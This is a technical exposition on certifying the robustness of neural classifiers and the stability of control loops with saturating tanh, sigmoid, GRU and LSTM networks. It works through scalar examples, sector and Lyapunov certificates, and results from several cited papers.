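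The single-neuron classifiers y = σ(u − 0.5) and y = σ(1000(u − 0.5)) both choose class A if their output exceeds 1/2. Both switch class at u = 0.5, so they make the same decision for every input and are equally robust at, for example, u = 0.6.

| | σ(u − 0.5) | σ(1000(u − 0.5)) |
|---|---|---|
| slope at u = 0.6 | 0.249 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| largest slope anywhere | 0.25 | 250 |
| change certified by the largest slope | 0.0999 | 0.002 |
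| change certified by interval bounds | any below 0.1 | any below 0.1 |
| true distance to the other class | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the second neuron, a computer rounds σ(100) to exactly 1, and the formula σ(1 − σ) returns a slope of 0. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the input u unchanged, although it is allowed to change it by 0.2, so the neuron appears robust. Differentiating the pre-activation instead gives a slope of 1,000, and the attack succeeds immediately.

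The larger weight flattened the curve at u = 0.6 by making it much steeper at u = 0.5. A small slope at the data points therefore does not show that a network is robust, because a steep section may be nearby. The global Lipschitz certificate became 50 times smaller, although the decisions did not change.

Saturation helps if it persists over the whole set of possible inputs. In the two-layer network with the bound of 0.037, the output neuron stays saturated for every u between −1 and 1, so its slope is small throughout. Proving this requires the bounds on the pre-activation over the entire set that a certificate provides, so a gradient at one point is not enough.

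A failed attack shows only that one search, with one way of computing gradients, found no counterexample, and a better search may find one. A valid certificate rules out every counterexample in the stated set. Successful attacks are also useful because they limit how large a certified region can be. For the neuron above, an attack can find a misclassified input at a distance of 0.101, and interval bounds can exclude any within 0.099, so the nearest one lies between these distances.

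Xu and Sivaranjani ran both kinds of test on two MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons. They trained one normally and the other with a penalty on the derivatives of its outputs, which has the same aim as saturation. The penalised network had smaller local Lipschitz bounds and fewer successful attacks at every radius from 1/256 to 1/2. On average, its local bounds also certified input changes 6.14 times as large as those from the product of norms. If the code used correct slope limits for ELU, these local bounds hold throughout a ball around each tested image, so an attack with better gradients could not invalidate them.

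## Saturation in feedback loops

A network that controls a machine works in a feedback loop, because its output changes the machine's state and the new state is its next input. The state has to stay under control at every step, so a bound on one pass through the network is not enough. Saturation can make the state harder or easier to keep under control. Two systems, each with one state x and one tanh neuron, show why. Here x⁺ is the state one time step later.

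### A loop that saturation limits

The first system is

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7·tanh(x).

The plant (the system being controlled) grows by 20% per step if left alone, and the neuron counteracts this growth. Near zero, tanh(x) is close to x, so x⁺ is about 0.5x and the state quickly returns to rest. Far from zero, the neuron's correction never exceeds 0.7, while the growth of 0.2x has no limit. The two balance at |x| ≈ 3.4935. Starting from x = 4, the state moves to 4.10, 4.22, 4.37 and continues to grow without bound.

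The global sector [0, 1] is too loose to prove stability here because it contains the line y = 0. On that line there is no feedback, and the system reduces to x⁺ = 1.2x, which is unstable.

On an interval [−r, r], the local sector is [tanh(r)/r, 1]. If y = sx, then x⁺ = (1.2 − 0.7s)x, and the state shrinks as long as s is greater than 2/7. The lower limit tanh(r)/r stays above 2/7 up to r ≈ 3.4935. With y = tanh(x), the S-procedure gives

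x² − (x⁺)² = 1.96(y − (2/7)x)(x − y) + 0.03(2x − 7y)².

For 0 < |x| < 3.4935, both factors in the first term have the same sign as x, so the right-hand side is positive and |x⁺| < |x|. The next state is therefore also in the interval, and the argument applies again. For example, starting from |x| ≤ 3, the state shrinks by at least 3% per step. A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it returns to its equilibrium. The certificate covers this whole region, since the system stays at ±3.4935 if it starts there and diverges if it starts farther out.

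### A loop that saturation keeps bounded

In the system

x⁺ = 0.5x + 2·tanh(x)

the plant would settle by itself, but the neuron pushes it away from zero. The sector [0, 1] allows y = x, for which x⁺ = 2.5x, so sector constraints alone cannot show that the state stays bounded. The range constraint 1 − y² ≥ 0 can:

16 − (x⁺)² = (1/2)(16 − x²) + 8(1 − y²) + (0.5x − 2y)².

If |x| ≤ 4, all three terms are nonnegative, so |x⁺| ≤ 4. A state that starts in the interval [−4, 4] therefore stays there. If |x| > 4, the excess over 4 at least halves at each step, since |x⁺| − 4 ≤ (|x| − 4)/2. The only property of tanh that this proof uses is that its outputs lie between −1 and 1.

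Zero is an unstable equilibrium, and the state settles at about 3.997 or −3.997 from every other starting point. The certificate therefore does not show that the state returns to zero, but the interval it proves is almost as small as possible, because any valid interval must contain both values.

### A certificate for a whole network

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak) extends the local-sector argument to a linear plant with many states and a controller with many neurons. Here x is the plant's state, v is a neuron's pre-activation, y is its output, and Δ marks a deviation from the equilibrium. As before, assumed intervals for the first-layer pre-activations determine the intervals in later layers, and each neuron gets a local sector [αᵢ, βᵢ] centred on its equilibrium point. The stability proof needs a positive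 definite matrix P and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 that satisfy two conditions.

The matrix P defines a Lyapunov function V(x) = ΔxᵀPΔx, and the candidate region is the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1. The first condition makes V fall at each step whenever the sectors hold. It requires

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(Δyᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δyᵢ)

to be negative for all nonzero deviations, including ones that the network cannot produce. The other condition keeps the ellipsoid inside the assumed intervals. If wᵢ is the weight vector of a first-layer neuron and dᵢ is the half-width of its interval, then

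wᵢᵀP⁻¹wᵢ ≤ dᵢ².

The left-hand side is the square of the largest deviation in that pre-activation over the ellipsoid. A semidefinite programme can handle both conditions together.

The proof that the state stays in the region is by induction on time steps. It is not circular, because it uses the sectors at step k only to show where the state is at step k + 1. The starting state is in the ellipsoid by assumption. Suppose that the state is in the ellipsoid at step k. By the containment condition, which does not depend on the sectors, all pre-activations at step k lie in their intervals. The sectors therefore hold at step k, so V does not increase, and the state at step k + 1 is in the ellipsoid too.

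The containment condition is needed because V can decrease even as the state leaves the assumed intervals. With V = x₁² + x₂² and a neuron whose sector holds for |x₁| ≤ 1, a step from (0.9, 2) to (2, 0) lowers V from 4.81 to 4 but takes x₁ out of the interval, where V is no longer guaranteed to decrease. The guarantee therefore covers only starts inside the unit disc, the largest sublevel set of V contained in |x₁| ≤ 1.

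Widening the assumed intervals leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, and if the intervals are too wide there may be no certificate. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of widths and keeping the one that gives the largest region.

### The pendulum and the vehicle

The first example is an upright pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor limited to 0.7 newton metres. The controller is a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases, trained by reinforcement learning. The analysis uses sector bounds for the pendulum's nonlinearity θ − sin θ, the motor's limit and the 64 neurons. It assumes angles up to 0.73 radians (42°) and first-layer pre-activations between −0.1 and 0.1.

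On that narrow interval, the local sector for tanh is [0.997, 1], so the certificate covers only states at which the first layer is almost linear. Yin and colleagues plot the certified ellipse with simulated trajectories, but they do not give the size of the ellipse or of the true region. The motor could hold the pendulum still at up to about 72°, where gravity's torque reaches 0.7 newton metres, so a certificate limited to angles below 42° may omit many states from which recovery is possible.

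In the other example, a controller steers a car at 28 m/s along a straight lane. The car model has four states: the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. The controller again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The certificate also allows for an error in the steering actuator with a gain of up to 0.1.

For the car, they compared local sectors alone with local sectors plus an "off-by-one" constraint, a simple Zames–Falb multiplier that links each neuron's values at successive time steps. The traces and determinants below are for first-layer intervals with a half-width of 0.6.

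| constraints | trace of P | determinant of P⁻¹ | largest half-width with a certificate | tanh sector at that width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| local sectors | 4.4 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 0.67 | [0.873, 1] |
| local sectors and off-by-one | 2.9 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.4 | [0.632, 1] |

An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as the paper states. The off-by-one constraint makes the determinant 3.4 times as large, so the region's volume grows by a factor of about 1.85. The constraint also makes certificates possible with much more saturation in the first layer, but it adds one state per neuron to the analysis, 64 in this case, which makes P larger. For the car, there is no simulated region to compare with.

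### Equilibria on a flat part of the curve

A bias can place a neuron's equilibrium where its curve is nearly flat. Consider one sigmoid neuron with bias b:

x⁺ = 1.2x − 2.8(σ(x + b) − σ(b)).

An output bias can subtract σ(b), which keeps the equilibrium at x = 0 for every b. With b = 0, the system is the first tanh system with its state doubled. A larger b moves the sector's centre, (b, σ(b)), to where the neuron responds less to a change in x. The table shows the effect, and its last column gives the largest interval |x| < r that a local sector centred at that point can certify.

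| b | slope of σ at b | x⁺/x near zero | region of attraction | certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 | −6.99 to 6.99 | −6.99 to 6.99 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.65 | −10.23 to 3.63 | −3.63 to 3.63 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.91 | −12.33 to 1.01 | −1.01 to 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 1.07 | none | none |

With b = 2, the neuron already outputs 0.88 at the equilibrium. If x rises, the output can grow by only 0.12, which soon becomes too little to stabilize the plant. If x falls, the neuron moves into the steep part of its curve and corrects more strongly. The region of attraction is therefore lopsided, and a symmetric interval covers only 15% of it.

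This loss comes from the quadratic Lyapunov function, not from the sector constraint. A quadratic function gives the same value to x and −x, so the nearer edge determines the size of its region. For x between −12.33 and 1.01, the line from the centre to the corresponding point of the graph has a slope above 1/14, which is enough to make x shrink without changing sign. A Lyapunov function that scales positive and negative deviations differently would certify the whole region.

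Once b exceeds about 2.48, the equilibrium is unstable, so no local certificate can exist. With b = 3, a trajectory that starts slightly above zero diverges, while one that starts slightly below zero settles at about −0.99, where the pre-activation is 2.01 and the neuron is responsive enough to stabilize the loop.

If the plant is stable without the neuron, a flat curve is an advantage. The system x⁺ = 0.5x + 2·tanh(x) has a stable equilibrium at 3.997 because tanh is nearly flat there. The stability analysis then depends on the sector's upper limit. The explicit formula of Yin and colleagues sets this limit to 1, which allows deviations to grow by a factor of 2.5 per step. But for positive x, every line from the equilibrium point to another point on the graph has a slope below 1/4, so deviations shrink. This tighter limit certifies convergence from every start between 0 and 7.99, an interval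 symmetric about the equilibrium, although the true region of attraction is all positive x.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network contains its own feedback loop. Engineers often train such a network as a model of a plant and then design a controller for the model. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves that a global sector certificate can exist for these loops only if a single quadratic Lyapunov function proves the system stable both with every activation replaced by y = v and with every activation replaced by y = 0. The plant with growth factor 1.2 is unstable with y = 0, so it has no such certificate. The controller in the paper's example also fails with y = 0, because it contains an integrator that does not return to equilibrium without the network's response.

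"Sector narrowing", one of two proposed regional alternatives, uses the local sector [h/(1 + h), 1] for a chosen h > 0, together with the interval on which it holds. A larger h gives a tighter sector on a smaller interval. An algorithm finds the smallest workable h, increases it in steps and keeps the largest certified region, so the intervals do not have to be fixed in advance. A suitable h always exists if the linearised loop is stable.

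The alternative condition starts from the ideal saturation sat(v), which equals v between −1 and 1 and stays at the nearer limit elsewhere. For any number g between −1 and 1,

(v − sat(v))(sat(v) + g) ≥ 0.

If |g| ≤ 1, then (v − sat(v))(sat(v) − g) ≥ 0, because the first factor is zero when v is between −1 and 1, and the two factors never have opposite signs outside that range. The solver can choose g as a linear function of the state, which gives the certificate extra freedom. Applying this condition to tanh also requires the sector [0, 0.2384] for the difference sat(v) − tanh(v).

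For the plant with growth factor 1.2, sector narrowing with h = 0.4 recovers the exact region, |x| < 3.49. The condition based on sat(v) certifies only |x| < 1.91, because it allows the worst cases of the two sectors to occur together. In a larger example, La Bella and colleagues used a recurrent tanh network with three states to model a tank in which an alkaline flow controls acidity. There the condition based on sat(v) certified the larger region, but it had numerical problems with more than three states, while sector narrowing worked at every size they tried, up to 50 states. They also found that controllers designed for better disturbance rejection had smaller certified regions. They compared the two certified regions with each other, not with the simulated region.

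Besides a return to equilibrium, some control methods require any two trajectories with the same inputs to approach each other, for example so that a state estimate converges to the true state. In *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025) use local slope limits to design controllers and state estimators with this property. Their constraint requires the activation's slope to be at least 1 − 1/h, which for tanh holds exactly when |v| ≤ artanh(1/√h).

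The stronger property holds in a much smaller region. With the growth factor of 1.2, two nearby states approach each other only where the slope of tanh exceeds 2/7, that is, where |x| < 1.24. Trajectories that start at 3.0 and 3.2 both converge to zero, but after one step the distance between them has grown from 0.20 to 0.24.

Ravasio and colleagues acknowledge that the certified sets may be small. They address this with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead. Each plan must end inside the certified set but may start outside it, so the controller works from more states than the set contains.

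Ignoring a property of the activation can also make a certificate weaker than necessary. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some recent conditions use only the fact that the activation never stretches distances, which allows slopes from −1 to 1. Tanh and the sigmoid are also increasing, so their slopes are never negative. If a continuous-time neuron's state x changes at the rate −x − 5·tanh(x), slopes between 0 and 1 keep the derivative of this rate at or below −1, so all trajectories converge. If slopes down to −1 are allowed, the derivative could be as high as +4, and the proof fails.

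### Gates that bound the state

In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), each entry of the state follows

x⁺ = z·x + (1 − z)·tanh(W_r u + U_r(f·x) + b_r),

where u is the input and z and f are sigmoid gates, with values between 0 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old one and a number between −1 and 1. If every entry starts between −1 and 1, it therefore stays there, whatever the weights. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove this and show that states from outside enter the box in finite time.

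Staying in a box is a weak form of stability. Input-to-state stability also requires the influence of the starting state to fade, and Bonassi and colleagues prove it for a GRU with inputs between −1 and 1 if

‖U_r‖·f̄ < 1, where f̄ = σ(‖(W_f U_f b_f)‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the largest row sum of absolute values, and f̄ is an upper bound on the gate f. Since f̄ is between 1/2 and 1, the condition holds whenever ‖U_r‖ ≤ 1 and fails whenever ‖U_r‖ ≥ 2.

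The formula treats a negative bias as positive. If the absolute values of a gate's weights add up to 1 and its bias is −3, its pre-activation is at most −2 and its output never exceeds 0.12, but the formula uses σ(4) ≈ 0.98. Interval arithmetic with the bias's true sign would allow ‖U_r‖ up to 8.4 instead of 1.02.

For two trajectories to converge, their condition is stricter. For states that start in the box, it can be written as

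‖U_r‖(‖U_f‖/4 + f̄) + [(1 + r̄)/(4(1 − z̄))]·‖U_z‖ < 1,

where z̄ and r̄ are upper limits on the gate z and on the size of the tanh term. Both factors of 1/4 come from the sigmoid's global slope limit. If z̄ is close to 1, the bracket becomes enormous. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) describes the GRU conditions as conservative for this kind of reason: they rely on worst-case norms and global Lipschitz constants.

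The identity σ′ = σ(1 − σ) removes the problem. When z is near 1, the state forgets slowly because 1 − z is small, but the gate's slope z(1 − z) is small too. Differentiating the GRU's update shows that a small difference between two states grows by at most the factor

z + (1 − z)[‖U_r‖(‖U_f‖/4 + f̄) + z(1 + r̄)‖U_z‖].

This is below 1 if the bracketed expression is below 1. The coefficient of ‖U_z‖ is now at most z̄(1 + r̄), which never exceeds the published coefficient because z̄(1 − z̄) ≤ 1/4. For z̄ = 0.95 and r̄ close to 1, the coefficient falls from 10 to 1.9.

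Bonassi and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated system of four water tanks, using a GRU with three layers of seven units. Training with a penalty for violating the condition gave an average fit of 97.05%, compared with 97.21% without it, but took 640 passes through the data instead of 383. The condition requires a value below zero, and the network trained without the penalty exceeded that limit by more than 3,000. Its predictions were almost the same, so the size of the violation reveals little about its behaviour. The factor 1/(1 − z̄) could account for a violation this large. If a gate's absolute weights and bias add up to 9, the published coefficient is already about 4,000.

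A long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores its memory in a separate state c, with c⁺ = f·c + i·tanh(…), where f and i are gates. If f never exceeds f̄ < 1 and i never exceeds ī, the memory ends up within ī/(1 − f̄) of zero, by the same argument that gave the limit of 4 for the scalar system. The condition for input-to-state stability in Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, requires more. Part of it is

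(1 + ō)f̄ < 1,

where ō is the upper limit on the output gate. Since ō is at least 1/2, f̄ must be below 2/3. The network then loses at least a third of its stored memory at every step and retains less than 2% after ten steps, so the condition excludes any LSTM with a long memory. A forget-gate bias above 0.69 is enough to violate it.

*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes a related LSTM condition by using a tighter invariant set, which is a set that the state cannot leave once inside. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) applies the same combination of an invariant set and the slope limit of 1/4 to a simpler gated unit.

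A stability condition of this type also bounds the LSTM's outputs, but Bonassi and colleagues warn that the bound may be far too loose. For a five-cell LSTM that modelled an acidity process with a fit of 98%, they instead estimated the output range from 2,964 random simulations, and the estimate was close to the range of the real process. With 99.9999% confidence, the estimated range contains the LSTM's outputs with probability at least 99% for inputs drawn in the same way, so rare inputs could still produce outputs outside it.

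### Training a controller together with its certificate

If a trained controller has no stability certificate, an engineer can include the stability condition in the training. The condition then multiplies the unknown network weights by the unknown matrix P, so it is no longer convex. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these products with new variables, which makes the condition convex again. Training then alternates between fitting the network to an expert's control actions and solving a semidefinite programme, with a penalty on the difference between the two solutions.

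Their controllers make wind turbines release extra power when the frequency of a small electricity grid drops. In a detailed simulation with a power imbalance of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the neural network but only to about 59.5 Hz, the safety limit, with it. The certificate covers only the return to equilibrium in a simplified linear model, not the safety limit, which some trajectories of that model slightly crossed.

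The certificate also has a gap because Kamal and colleagues assume local sectors but impose no condition that keeps the pre-activations in the intervals where those sectors hold. They would not need this condition with the global sector [0, 1], provided that the grid model is stable without the network. The proof also omits biases and the deadband that sets small control signals to zero in the simulation. The training rewards a larger ellipsoid, but they report no certified region.

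*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* computes a guaranteed stability region for plants in which the control input multiplies the state, but states that its constraints make the result conservative. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) uses local sectors centred on the equilibrium for controllers that update at irregular times. Stability tests can be much simpler for positive systems, whose states never become negative. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* reduces the test to checking the loop with two linear gains, −3 and −1.276 in its example. Local sectors then certify stability from starting states with a measured output of up to 5.12.

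Saturation can also be part of the controller's design. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) defines the control signal as tanh(N(x) − N(0)), where N is a network, scaled to the actuator's limits. The signal is therefore zero at the equilibrium and always within the limits, so training and verification don't need a separate constraint to enforce them.

Few of these results allow a numerical comparison between certified and simulated regions. For systems with two or three states, one can easily make this comparison by simulating a grid of starting states, using the number that return to the equilibrium to estimate the volume they fill, and dividing the volume of the certified ellipsoid by that estimate. The ratio can vary widely. Among the scalar systems above, it is 100% for the tanh neuron with its equilibrium at zero and 15% for the sigmoid neuron with a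 bias of 2, although the plant is the same and both certificates use the best local sector.
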